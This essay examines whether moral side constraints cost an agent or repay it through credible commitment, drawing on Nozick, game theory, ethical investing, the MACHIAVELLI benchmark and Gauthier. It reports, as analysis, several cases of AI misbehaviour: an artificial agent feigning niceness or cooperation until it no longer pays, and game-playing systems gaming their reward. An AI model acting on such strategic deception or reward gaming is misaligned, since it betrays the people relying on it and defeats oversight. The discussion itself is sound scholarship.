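# Do moral side constraints weaken an agent, or repay their cost through credible commitment?

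## Side constraints, capability and commitment

A moral side constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act however much the act would advance the agent's goals. Moral philosophers have mostly asked whether people really are bound by such rules. A more practical question is how having a side constraint affects an agent's success.

Suppose two stamp dealers trade by post, each sending a parcel before seeing what the other has sent, and only one of them is able to break a promise. If they trade with each other, he can send an empty envelope and keep her stamps, but she cannot do the same to him. Both also trade with dozens of collectors over the year, and collectors talk. Those who know her readily send their best stamps, while those who know him send rubbish or nothing. Which dealer has the better collection by December depends not only on their characters but also on how far word travels,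 how well he hides his record, and how often she meets people like him.

### A constraint is not a goal

The term "side constraint" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to explain what it is for a person to have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes a hard case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. Nozick holds that A must not kill B, even though W will then violate the same right three times. His reason is that people lead separate lives, so the gain to X, Y and Z does not make up for B's loss. This argument does not depend on whether A does well or badly by holding back, so it does not settle whether constraints benefit the agent who keeps them.

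A goal works differently. Suppose that one lie today would keep five other people from lying tomorrow. An agent whose goal is to reduce lying in the world should tell the lie, but an agent under a constraint against lying will not. Nozick called the goal version, in the case of rights, a "utilitarianism of rights", which a University at Buffalo reading guide to the chapter contrasts with his own view of rights as limits on action. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, says that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids one instance even to prevent two or more other people from each committing a comparable one. A *side* constraint, on Portmore's account, is stricter because it also forbids the act as a way to minimize one's own violations. Without that stricter rule, a dealer who only wants to break as few promises as possible over her lifetime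 would break today's promise to a collector if that saved her from breaking five next year, and the collector would lose his money.

The honesty rules that the AI company Anthropic has published for its Claude models work like a constraint in this respect, because they cover what Claude itself sincerely asserts. They do not give Claude the goal of increasing honesty in the world, and other principles determine whether it should help a user with a task such as compiling a report on manipulation tactics.

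How strict a constraint has to be is disputed. According to *Principles of Health Care Ethics* (2007), Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden intentionally killing an innocent person, even to save two others from the same fate. Nozick left open what to do in the face of "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) says his chapter slides from "to some extent" to "entirely", turning an argument for giving rights some weight into an argument for giving them all of it. Portmore describes a way to keep the rule absolute but make the forbidden act very specific. His example forbids taking more than a chance *n* of murdering someone to save *n* × 1,000 lives. Spinning a wheel that has an even chance of killing a bystander is then wrong if it saves 499 people and permissible if it saves 500.

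In practice, a threshold of this kind sets the point at which the agent will abandon its restraint, so anyone who relies on that restraint has to ask whether circumstances, or an enemy, could meet the threshold. A threshold of hundreds of lives will hardly worry a stamp collector, but a low one would.

### Capability, options and credible commitment

An agent's *option set* is the range of actions open to it. Physics limits everyone's option set. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) describes Nozick as starting from the idea that an agent alone in the world would face no other limit. A side constraint removes acts that physics allows. The honest dealer could leave an envelope empty, but she never will. A prediction of her behaviour can therefore exclude that option, though a stranger looking at her desk couldn't tell.

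*Capability* here means how well an agent will achieve its goals, on average, across a stated range of situations. This is close to Armstrong's definition in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which is based on whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, not on its inner workings. The range matters because a constraint can badly hurt an agent's results in one encounter and still raise its average over a year, or the reverse. A claim that constraints weaken or strengthen an agent is therefore empty unless it specifies which encounters are included.

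A *commitment* is an arrangement that makes it impossible for an agent to change course later, or leaves the agent worse off if it does. It is *credible* if the other party believes, for good reason, that the agent will carry it out. A secret promise may bind its author completely but influence nobody. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) addresses both commitment and credibility when he considers an agent that loses good deals because partners cannot trust it to deliver. He suggests that such an agent might adopt honouring its past commitments as a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, *and* let others verify that it has this goal.

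It might need to go so far because, as Armstrong points out in a footnote, an artificial agent skilled at cooperation would drop cooperation once it no longer served its purpose. A partner who understands this has to keep asking whether the agent is about to stop cooperating.

### The standing payoffs

Game theorists study the dealers' predicament under the name of the *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other. Two parties choose at the same moment, and neither can see the other's choice. Throughout what follows the payoffs are these:

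| | Partner keeps the deal | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps the deal** | 3 each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent betrays** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

An agent scores higher by betraying its partner, whatever the partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner keeps the deal, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner betrays it. But if both agents follow this reasoning, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by keeping the deal. If they took turns betraying each other, each would average 2.5, which is still less than 3.

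The numbers allow a first rough answer about the two dealers. Let her always keep the deal, and let *p* be the share of her partners who keep it too. She averages 3*p*. Let him always betray, and let *q* be the share of his partners who nonetheless keep their side. He gets 5 from those and 1 from the rest, an average of 1 + 4*q*. So she comes out ahead when

3*p* > 1 + 4*q*.

If partners treat her and him alike, *p* equals *q* and she always loses. Even if every partner deals fairly with her, she wins only if fewer than half deal fairly with him. If no more than a third deal fairly with her, she cannot win even if none deal fairly with him. The model is crude (she cannot turn down a bad partner, and he never behaves well for show), but it correctly identifies the source of any benefit she gets from the constraint, which is the difference between how others treat her and how they treat him.

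Nozick himself allows a softer rule in some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chapter 4 of his book permits some violations without the victim's consent if the violator pays due compensation. If the payoffs are money and a dealer who betrays must repay his partner's loss of 3, he keeps 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 he would have had honestly. With these numbers, a duty to compensate in full removes the temptation just as a ban does. But either someone must enforce that duty, or the dealer must always pay what he owes, which is itself a constraint.

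### Constraints against betrayal, attack and yielding

Moral rules forbid many things, and we have no reason to expect them all to affect an agent's success in the same way. It helps to sort them into three families.

Constraints against *betrayal*, such as promise-keeping and honesty, rule out moves that would exploit another party's trust, but they might also lead others to trust the agent more. The prisoner's dilemma is the natural model for these constraints.

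Constraints against *attack and threats* forbid an agent to harm others, or threaten to, in order to get its way. A neighbour who knows of the constraint has less to fear and so less reason to arm or strike first, but he may also have less reason to behave well. Much depends on the constraint's exact wording. Nozick's constraint forbids *unprovoked* killing and so permits self-defence, whereas a pacifist who is known to refuse to hit back gives aggressors no reason to fear retaliation from him.

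Constraints against *yielding* forbid an agent to take part in a wrong even under pressure. Suppose that W, whom A merely happens to be able to stop in Nozick's case, instead threatens to kill X, Y and Z unless A kills B. An agent whose goal is fewer killings complies, which means W can use such threats to get anybody killed. An agent under a constraint refuses. If W knows this beforehand, his threat has no purpose and he might never make it; if he doesn't know, or would enjoy carrying it out anyway, three people die. Unlike the first two families, which restrain an agent that has the upper hand, this one applies when someone else has the upper hand over the agent.

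An agent can have any of these without the others. A gangster may scrupulously keep his word while threatening people for a living. So promise-keeping and pacifism may well differ in whether they benefit the agent overall.

### The case that constraints weaken, and the reply

The argument that constraints weaken an agent compares a constrained agent with a twin that has the same goals, knowledge and intelligence but no constraint. The twin can do everything the original can, and it can also lie when lying serves its goals better than honesty. It therefore does at least as well in every situation, and strictly better in some. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the theory of AI, argues similarly that an agent that wants only paperclips does not need to love science to be good at it, because it can see that research leads to more paperclips. The same entry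 lists "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the policies open to such an agent. If a love of truth adds nothing to an agent's skill at physics, it is hard to see at first why a love of honesty should add to its skill at trade. Rigid rules can also work badly in situations that nobody anticipated, as Anthropic concedes, though it does set a few absolute prohibitions for Claude.

The reply is that trading partners, rivals and enemies, unlike electrons, adjust to the agent they think they are facing. If they know which twin is constrained, the unconstrained twin still has more options, but it no longer faces the same situations as the other. People offer it worse deals, watch it more closely, or threaten it because they expect it to give in. A known limit can therefore be worth more than the options it removes. This point is the basis of the philosopher David Gauthier's theory of morality as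 rational agreement. Anthropic's account of its prohibitions also lists advantages that depend on observers, namely that the prohibitions make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable.

Each argument is sound under its own assumptions. If everyone else's behaviour is fixed, it is close to a matter of logic that the twin without the constraint cannot do worse, but this does not follow if others can respond. The disagreement is about facts: how well others can tell the twins apart, whether the unconstrained twin can fake the constraint or adopt it when needed, and how many of the agents they meet respond to character at all.

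### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The question bears on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent artificial agent might want only to make paperclips or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

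Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's intelligence. Arbital distinguishes a weak form, that such an agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs, from a strong form, which adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient.

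Some philosophers doubt even this. One objection is that an agent far better than humans at reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and would see that making paperclips does not justify destroying a world. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that an agent can know what it ought to do without caring about it. It might write excellent ethics papers and still make paperclips, because its present goals give it no reason to change them. A second objection appeals to moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Dung replies that internalism only concerns which judgements count as sincere. If a machine declares killing wrong and then kills without hesitation, the internalist concludes that the declaration was not sincere, but the machine has still killed. He also cites game-playing systems that learn to circle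 endlessly, collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. These systems pursue a silly goal with great skill, though in a narrow setting, and Dung allows that broad real-world ability might restrict the goals a system can have.

If the thesis is true, a capable immoral agent is possible, but the thesis doesn't establish how that agent would fare against a moral one. Even the strong form, which holds that pursuing a strange goal adds no difficulty to the agent's thinking, leaves this open. An agent may think flawlessly and still have too few partners because others refuse to trust it.

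The word "moral" also tends to obscure the difference between goals and constraints. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals. But an agent with kindly goals may have no constraints, like the well-meaning person who would kill B to save X, Y and Z, and an agent with purely selfish goals may be incapable of breaking a promise. A partner who learns that an agent means well therefore still does not know whether it will keep its promises. If constraints hinder an agent's goals more than they help, the kindly agent and the selfish one both have a reason to shed them, and competition might remove the agents that do not. But even the selfish agent has a reason to want any constraints that are useful to it on balance.

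## What removing options costs, and when it can help

The claim that a constraint never helps the agent that has it rests on a short proof. Let *A* be the set of acts open to an agent, and let *B* be what remains after a rule strikes some of them out. Write *u*(*a*) for how far act *a* would advance the agent's goals on average, and let *b* be the best act in *B*. Every act in *B* is also in *A*, so *b* is in *A* too, and the best act in *A* must be at least as good:

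best *u* in *A* ≥ best *u* in *B*.

The agent loses nothing if the rule still permits one of the best acts in *A*. Otherwise, it loses the difference in value between the best act in *A* and the best act still permitted. Averaging over many situations cannot produce a gain, because each situation contributes either a loss or zero.

The proof relies on *u*(*a*) being the same whether the agent can choose from all of *A* or only from *B*. That assumption fails once others respond to the agent's limits. The proof also relies on the agent picking the best act available, which is false of any agent that makes mistakes. If an agent makes no mistakes and nobody responds to its limits, a constraint can only leave it worse off or make no difference.

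### Shadow prices

The *shadow price* of a limit is the extra goal value an agent would get, per unit, by relaxing the limit slightly. Suppose a farmer who draws *x* units of water from a river earns 12*x* − *x*² from her crops. She would earn the most, 36, by taking 6 units. But villages downstream also need water, so she refuses to take more than *L* units.

| Limit *L* | Income | Total cost of the limit | Shadow price per unit |
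|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 36 | 0 | 0 |

She loses nothing under a limit of 6 or more, since she never wanted the water it forbids. Just below 6 the loss is tiny (0.01 at a limit of 5.9), but it grows with the square of how far the limit is below 6. The shadow price also measures her temptation to cheat, which is small at a limit of 5 and considerably larger at 3.

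A ban on lying can't be adjusted in this way. In each situation, the agent loses the difference in value between the best act overall and the best honest act, which is zero when the best act is honest. If a dealer's best move is a lie in one deal out of fifty, and that lie would earn her £100 more than her best honest move, the ban costs her £2 a deal on average. An agent can therefore lose less by following a rule against something monstrous than by following a rule against something petty, because people seldom have anything to gain from the monstrous act.

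### Investors who avoid sin stocks

The stock market comes close to meeting the proof's conditions, because a small investor pays the same price for a share whatever else she would refuse to buy. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Between 1965 and 2006, these "sin stocks" returned 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month more than comparable stocks, or about 3% a year, after adjustment for four factors that commonly predict returns. A second method gave 29 basis points. The gap was still 21 basis points without tobacco shares, which may have done unexpectedly well for reasons of their own.

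Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the gap to the abstainers. Pension funds, universities and other institutions exposed to public criticism tend to avoid these shares. Institutions held about 23% of the typical sin company, compared with 28% of comparable companies. With fewer buyers, the shares are cheaper, so those who buy them earn more. Part of the extra return compensates for the risk of lawsuits, which abstainers avoid. On this account, the constraint costs each abstainer more when many others share it, because a lone abstainer would not move the price, but many together lower it and so raise the return each gives up.

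If sin stocks would have made up 2% of an investor's portfolio, giving up 3% a year on that part costs her only 0.06% a year overall. A broader rule can cost far more. Hong and Kacperczyk cite a 2003 calculation by Geczy, Stambaugh and Levin for investors who restrict themselves to mutual funds with social objectives. The restriction was as bad as losing 0.3% a month for an investor who thinks several common factors drive returns, and more than 1% a month for one who believes in the skill of fund managers.

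Later researchers have disputed whether sin stocks earn a premium. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that two further factors, profitability and cautious investment, fully account for the returns. Swedroe, in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, reports a similar result by Richey, whose vice stocks beat the market by 2.5% to 2.9% a year under older models but by only 0.1% once the model included those two factors. If that is right, the constraint is nearly free, because an investor can instead buy other profitable companies that invest cautiously. But Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, adjusted for seven factors and still found a premium of 43 basis points a month over 1963–2018. They also found that the premium grew in the decade after Hong and Kacperczyk published, when many other known market anomalies were fading and ethical investing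 was becoming more popular. The dispute is about whether the market offers a good substitute for sin stocks, and how much any constraint weakens an agent nearly always depends on whether the agent has a good substitute for the forbidden act.

### Ethical steering in text games

Artificial agents allow a more direct test, since researchers can run the same agent with and without a conscience. In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games in which annotators labelled the available choices for deception, killing, theft and similar wrongs. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues ran several agents on ten of these games in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). They report points as a percentage of those available, and scale the violations score so that random play gets 100.

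| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Trained for points, half steered by an ethics classifier | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Fully steered by the classifier | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |

The artificial conscience lowered the agent's score by about 2 points, or 7%, and cut its violations by about a third. Steering after training lowered the score far more, but most of that loss comes from something other than forbidding actions. The classifier rates each choice by how likely it is to involve a given wrong, without regard to points, so a fully steered agent isn't trying to win and scores the same as random play. Half steering blends the agent's own policy with the classifier's, so the agent plays worse even in scenes where nobody could get hurt.

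None of these agents has a strict side constraint. An agent with one would rule out every choice it recognised as a violation, then take the highest-scoring choice left. The artificial conscience comes closest, but it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of a harmful choice, so the agent will still commit a violation if the reward is large enough. A strict ban would rule out those high-reward violations too, and might well lower the score by more than 2 points.

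Mujtaba and colleagues also tested LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, which scored 12.84 points by itself and 12.39 when its prompt urged it to behave ethically. The drop was only 0.45 points, but the model barely outscored random play even without the instruction, and an agent that makes poor use of its options can't lose much by giving some up.

The characters in these games follow scripts that react only to the player's actions. Because they don't take into account what the player would refuse to do, the player can't gain their trust by having a conscience.

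### A trust game

In the next case, the other party can think ahead. A collector can stay out of a deal with a dealer, which leaves them with 1 each, or trust him and send her stamps. If she sends them, he can honor the deal, which gives them 3 each, or betray her, which gives her 0 and him 5.

She works out his choice before making her own. Once he has the stamps, he would get 5 by betraying her and 3 by not betraying her, so he would betray her. She therefore stays out, and both get 1. Now suppose he cannot betray her and she knows it. She sends the stamps because 3 is better than 1, and both get 3. Losing the option with the highest payoff in the game has raised his own payoff from 1 to 3.

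The arithmetic of the subset proof is still correct, but its premise fails because the value of an act now depends on which other acts the dealer could have chosen. While betrayal is possible, even a sincere plan to keep his word is worth only 1 to him, because the stamps never arrive. Once betrayal is impossible, the same plan is worth 3. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the same difficulty as a risk, since systems that struggle to make credible commitments can miss gains that both sides want. All of this assumes that the collector can recognise a dealer who will not betray her, which is often hard in practice.

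Whether removing an option helps also depends on the other party's incentives. In the standing prisoner's dilemma, if one player can't betray and the partner knows it, the partner still does better by betraying, so the constrained player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, describes a similar game with a different outcome. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both players move at the same time, and one of them does better by acting selfishly whatever the partner does. But the partner is a conditional cooperator, who prefers to cooperate if he expects cooperation. When the first player gives up the selfish act, the partner cooperates too.

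| Game | Constrained player's payoff with the selfish act | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, partner moves first | 1 | 3 |
| Ishii's game, partner prefers to match | 1 | 2 |
| Standing prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 |

### Being free to choose a commitment

Some general theorems support von Stengel's claim that "the power to commit never hurts", but they apply to agents that can choose what to commit to, not necessarily to agents with fixed constraints. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) studies games in which one player, the leader, announces a binding strategy, which may be randomized, and the other player then makes the best reply. The leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning any pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. The leader also does at least as well as it could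 if both players took their cues from a shared random signal. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the analysis to games in which any blend of two strategies is itself a strategy.

The trust game shows how much this power differs from a moral constraint. Suppose the dealer can bind himself to keep faith with probability *k*. The collector expects 3*k* from trusting him, so she trusts him if *k* is above one third. He then expects 3*k* + 5(1 − *k*), or 5 − 2*k*, which is largest when *k* is as small as she will tolerate. A dealer who is reliably honest two times in five gets 4.2 on average and leaves her with 1.2, whereas complete honesty would get him only 3. But this partial commitment works only if she can check his odds, which she can hardly do from a single deal. A claim never to cheat is easier to check, because one exception would disprove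 it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who is free to choose its commitment would commit to betrayal and keep the payoff of 1. An agent already bound by its morality to cooperate gets 0. So the theorem implies that an agent should welcome the *ability* to bind itself, but not that any particular commitment is worth having.

*The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) models a situation closer to that of a constrained agent. Its leader can rule out some acts while leaving others open. For example, a fishing company's rivals can count the boats it sends out, which tells them the most it could catch but not how much it will catch. If the possible commitments divide the leader's range of actions into separate intervals, its payoff lies between those it would get with no commitment and with full commitment. With other sets of possible commitments, the leader can end up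 worse off than if it could not commit at all.

In one example from Bizzotto and colleagues, two identical firms decide how much to produce. The leader can promise to keep its output within a low range or outside it, and a leader that stays outside may still produce either a lot or very little. If the rival expects very little from a leader outside the range, it will produce a lot itself, so the leader commits to the low range. The leader then earns about a third less than it would if it could make no promises. The game also has an equilibrium that avoids this loss, so the result depends on what the rival expects. Bizzotto and colleagues find that adding to the available commitments helps the leader, but replacing them with narrower ones may hurt it. An agent that must accept a moral code whole or not at all has very few commitments to choose from.

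### Giving up options together

Both players may be able to discard options. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) adds a stage before play in which each player can rule out some of its own strategies, and shows that this can produce efficient outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Without that stage, players who reason back from the last round will betray each other in every round. The extra stage doesn't help in a single round of the standing dilemma, because if both players were about to discard betrayal, either could do better by keeping it and betraying the other for a payoff of 5.

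Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, prove that in some games, discarding actions on both sides leads to outcomes better than every equilibrium of the original game. Ishii shows how two players might reach such outcomes in steps. In his example, each player has five actions, and the only equilibrium gives each a payoff of 1. The first player gives up one tempting action, which makes it safe for the second to give up two, and so on. Over four rounds of discarding, the payoffs they can expect rise from (1, 1) to (2, 2), then (3, 4), (6, 5) and finally (9, 10). With only one round, the first player would rather keep her most tempting action and get 10, and the deal would collapse.

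Players who can discard options won't necessarily use that ability well. In Ishii's smaller game, both players can also commit to the selfish acts they would have chosen anyway, and neither then gains by changing course alone. Discarding an option can also weaken a player, because an act that tempts her may be her means of punishing the other side. In the five-action game, one player must give up just such an action to be trusted, even though it would have kept her partner cooperating. Dutta and Ishii (2016), in *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination*, treat this trade-off between commitment and deterrence as a general feature of such games.

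### Visible distortions of an agent's aims

An agent can depart from pursuing its own payoff by accepting a constraint, or by wanting something slightly different from that payoff. The economists Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel argue in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions in what a player wants, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it.

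A numerical example illustrates their reasoning. Two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each produces 4 and earns 16. One firm then hires a manager who overvalues every unit sold by an amount *t*. If the rival doesn't notice, the manager produces a little too much and the firm earns 16 − *t*²/4. If the rival does notice, it expects the manager to produce more and cuts its own output, so the manager's firm earns 16 + 4*t*/3 − 2*t*²/9. With *t* = 1, the hidden distortion lowers profit to 15.75 and the visible one raises it to about 17.1. With *t* = 0.1, the hidden distortion lowers profit by 0.0025 and the visible one raises it by about 0.13.

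Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, derive the general version. A small distortion affects a player's payoff by changing what she does and by changing what the other player does. Her own act was already the best reply, so she loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it, just as the farmer lost almost nothing by taking 5.9 units of water instead of 6. The change in the other player's response, if it affects her payoff at all, does so in proportion to the distortion, so for small distortions this effect outweighs her direct loss. This version assumes that payoffs vary smoothly, that each pairing of types has a single equilibrium, and that the players' behaviour reflects each other's true aims. They also consider preferences that others observe imperfectly, and find that a plain payoff maximizer need not do better than others there either.

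This is weaker support for morality than it may appear, because a family of distortions can range, for example, from altruism to spite, and the theorem does not determine which direction is profitable. In the market just described, the profitable manager is the aggressive one. A considerate manager who undervalued each sale by 1 to leave room for the rival would cut the firm's profit to about 14.4, because the rival would sell more. Kindness does better in a joint venture where each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, because a partner who is visibly keener than self-interest warrants draws more effort from the other. Both results follow from a formula that Heifetz and colleagues give for the direction of the profitable distortion. The direction depends on whether more activity by the other side helps or harms the player, and whether it makes her own activity more or less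 worthwhile.

A side constraint also rules an act out entirely, sometimes at great loss to the agent, so the argument that a small distortion causes negligible direct loss does not apply. Someone who merely dislikes lying is closer to the player in the theorem than someone who will never lie.

### Agents that make mistakes

A separate argument for rules applies even to a hermit. Suppose she forages in a wood where 95% of the white mushrooms are edible and the rest are deadly. Using her own judgement, she eats 99% of the edible ones and 1% of the deadly ones. If a meal is worth 1 and her life 10,000, each white mushroom she finds brings an average gain of 0.95 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.94, and an average loss of 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 5. She would do better never to eat white mushrooms. Trusting her judgement would be better only if she mistook fewer than about one in 500 deadly mushrooms for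 edible ones.

The economist Ronald Heiner based a theory of rule-following on this comparison in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). Let *p* be the chance that an exceptional act is right in a given situation, *r* the chance that the agent takes it when it is right, and *w* the chance that the agent takes it when it is wrong. If a right use gains *g* and a wrong use loses *l*, the option is worth having only when

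*p* × *r* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *l*.

The subset proof does not cover this because it compares the best act in each set, and a fallible agent does not always choose the best act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made a related case for moral rules in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He argued that someone who concludes that it would be right to murder an innocent person is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. Suppose that one tempting lie in 100 would serve a person's goals, and that she judges tempting lies correctly nine times in ten. Of 1,000 tempting lies, she will approve 9 of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones. So when she approves a lie, the chance that it serves her goals is one in twelve. The odds would be worse if she were swayed by flattering reasons for doing what she already wanted to do.

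This gain comes from preventing mistakes, not from commitment. The forager's rule protects her just as well if nobody knows about it, and she would not need it if her eyesight were perfect. The dealer in the trust game, by contrast, made no mistake in wanting to betray the collector once he had her stamps, and his constraint did not benefit him until she knew about it.

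## How being unable to betray buys trust

In the trust game, the dealer's constraint raised his payoff from 1 to 3 because the collector knew that he could not betray her. Real collectors seldom know this, because they have only a letter and perhaps an hour's conversation to go on, and dishonest dealers also claim to be honest. *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier 1986) works out how well people must be able to judge each other's characters for an honest character to benefit the person who has it.

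### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair cooperative bargains, but only with people she expects to keep them too, so an obvious cheat can't exploit her. Otherwise she chooses as a straightforward maximizer would.

A constrained maximizer's disposition contains a narrow side constraint, which forbids her to betray a partner who she thinks will keep a fair deal, however much she would gain. If she spots a partner who will betray her, she betrays him too and gets 1, whereas the honest stamp dealer in the opening example kept every deal and got 0 from each such partner.

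Honesty for the sake of repeat business doesn't count as constraint. Suppose a stamp dealer has been honest for twenty years because his customers would otherwise leave, and he is about to post his last parcel before retiring, as part of a swap with a collector. If nobody can punish him any more, a straightforward maximizer in his position would send an empty envelope, while a constrained maximizer would send the stamps as long as he expected the collector to do the same.

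### Transparent agents

Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (first printed in 1993), Sobel (2020) describes how Gauthier contrasts two arguments about such agents, each meant to settle which disposition is better.

The argument for straightforward maximization assumes that the conduct of others is fixed. If half of an agent's partners will cooperate, a straightforward maximizer gets 5 from each of them and 1 from each of the rest, an average of 3. A constrained maximizer who can tell which partners will cooperate gets 3 and 1, an average of 2.

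In the argument for constraint, which Gauthier accepts, other people's conduct depends on what they see. No constrained maximizer will keep a deal with someone she can see is a straightforward maximizer, so a straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everybody. If a share *r* of the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer gets 3 from that share and 1 from the others, or 1 + 2*r* on average, so she does better whenever *r* is above zero. The first argument fails for transparent agents because it assumes, like the subset proof, that other people treat both agents alike.

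Even perfect transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If each will keep the deal provided the other will, they can follow that rule by both keeping it or both breaking it. They need another reason to expect cooperation, which an explicit agreement might give them.

Whether it is rational to keep a deal once the other party has trusted you is a separate dispute. But *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (Darwall, 1986) reports that even the philosopher Derek Parfit, who defends maximizing against arguments of this kind, accepts that straightforward maximizers will often do worse in prisoner's dilemmas. Each of their acts may be the best available at the time, but their disposition excludes them from agreements that would have benefited them.

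### Translucent agents

Parfit had also objected that an earlier version of Gauthier's theory took transparency for granted. Gauthier responded by assuming only that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

He scales the payoffs so that betraying a cooperator is worth 1 and being betrayed is worth 0. Mutual defection is worth *u*′ and mutual cooperation is worth a larger amount, *u*″. Dividing the standing payoffs by 5 gives *u*′ = 0.2 and *u*″ = 0.6. Agents meet at random. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the straightforward maximizer fools and exploits her with probability *q*; otherwise both defect.

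Everyone can therefore count on *u*′ as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ whenever she and another constrained agent recognise each other, and loses *u*′ whenever a straightforward maximizer fools her. Her expected payoff is

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*′ whenever he fools a constrained one, so he expects

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

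Her payoff is higher than his when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

With the standing payoffs, this becomes *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). The table shows the threshold for several values of *r*, and what each kind of agent earns, in the original units, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

| Share constrained, *r* | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained agent earns | Straightforward agent earns |
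|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 0.82 | 1.01 |

However many constrained agents there are, constraint is the better strategy only if they are at least twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a straightforward maximizer. The maximizer gains 4 by fooling a constrained agent (5 instead of 1), while two constrained agents who recognise each other gain only 2 each (3 instead of 1).

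The threshold is higher when constrained agents are scarce, because they gain from meeting each other and lose when straightforward maximizers exploit them. When *r* is 0.1, a constrained agent meets nine straightforward maximizers for every agent like her, so she has nine chances to lose 1 for each chance to gain 2. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, she averages 0.98, slightly less than if she had never trusted anyone.

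Gauthier accepts that constraint would not benefit an agent in a world of straightforward maximizers. He claims that it does benefit an agent among reasonably just people, and he believes that most of us live among such people and can judge their dispositions well enough. He supports that belief with informal remarks about human life rather than measurements.

### Corrections to the calculation

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that a constrained maximizer needs more than some chance of making and keeping an agreement to do better than a straightforward maximizer, because she will also sometimes be exploited. This corrects Gauthier's earlier essay "Reason and Maximization", which argued that some chance was enough because a straightforward maximizer has none. If being exploited is worth nothing, her chance of detecting a cheat, multiplied by the value of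 cooperation, must exceed the value of mutual defection. If cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1, that chance must be better than one in three. This test is easier to meet than the one in *Morals by Agreement* because it leaves out what a cheat gains when he succeeds.

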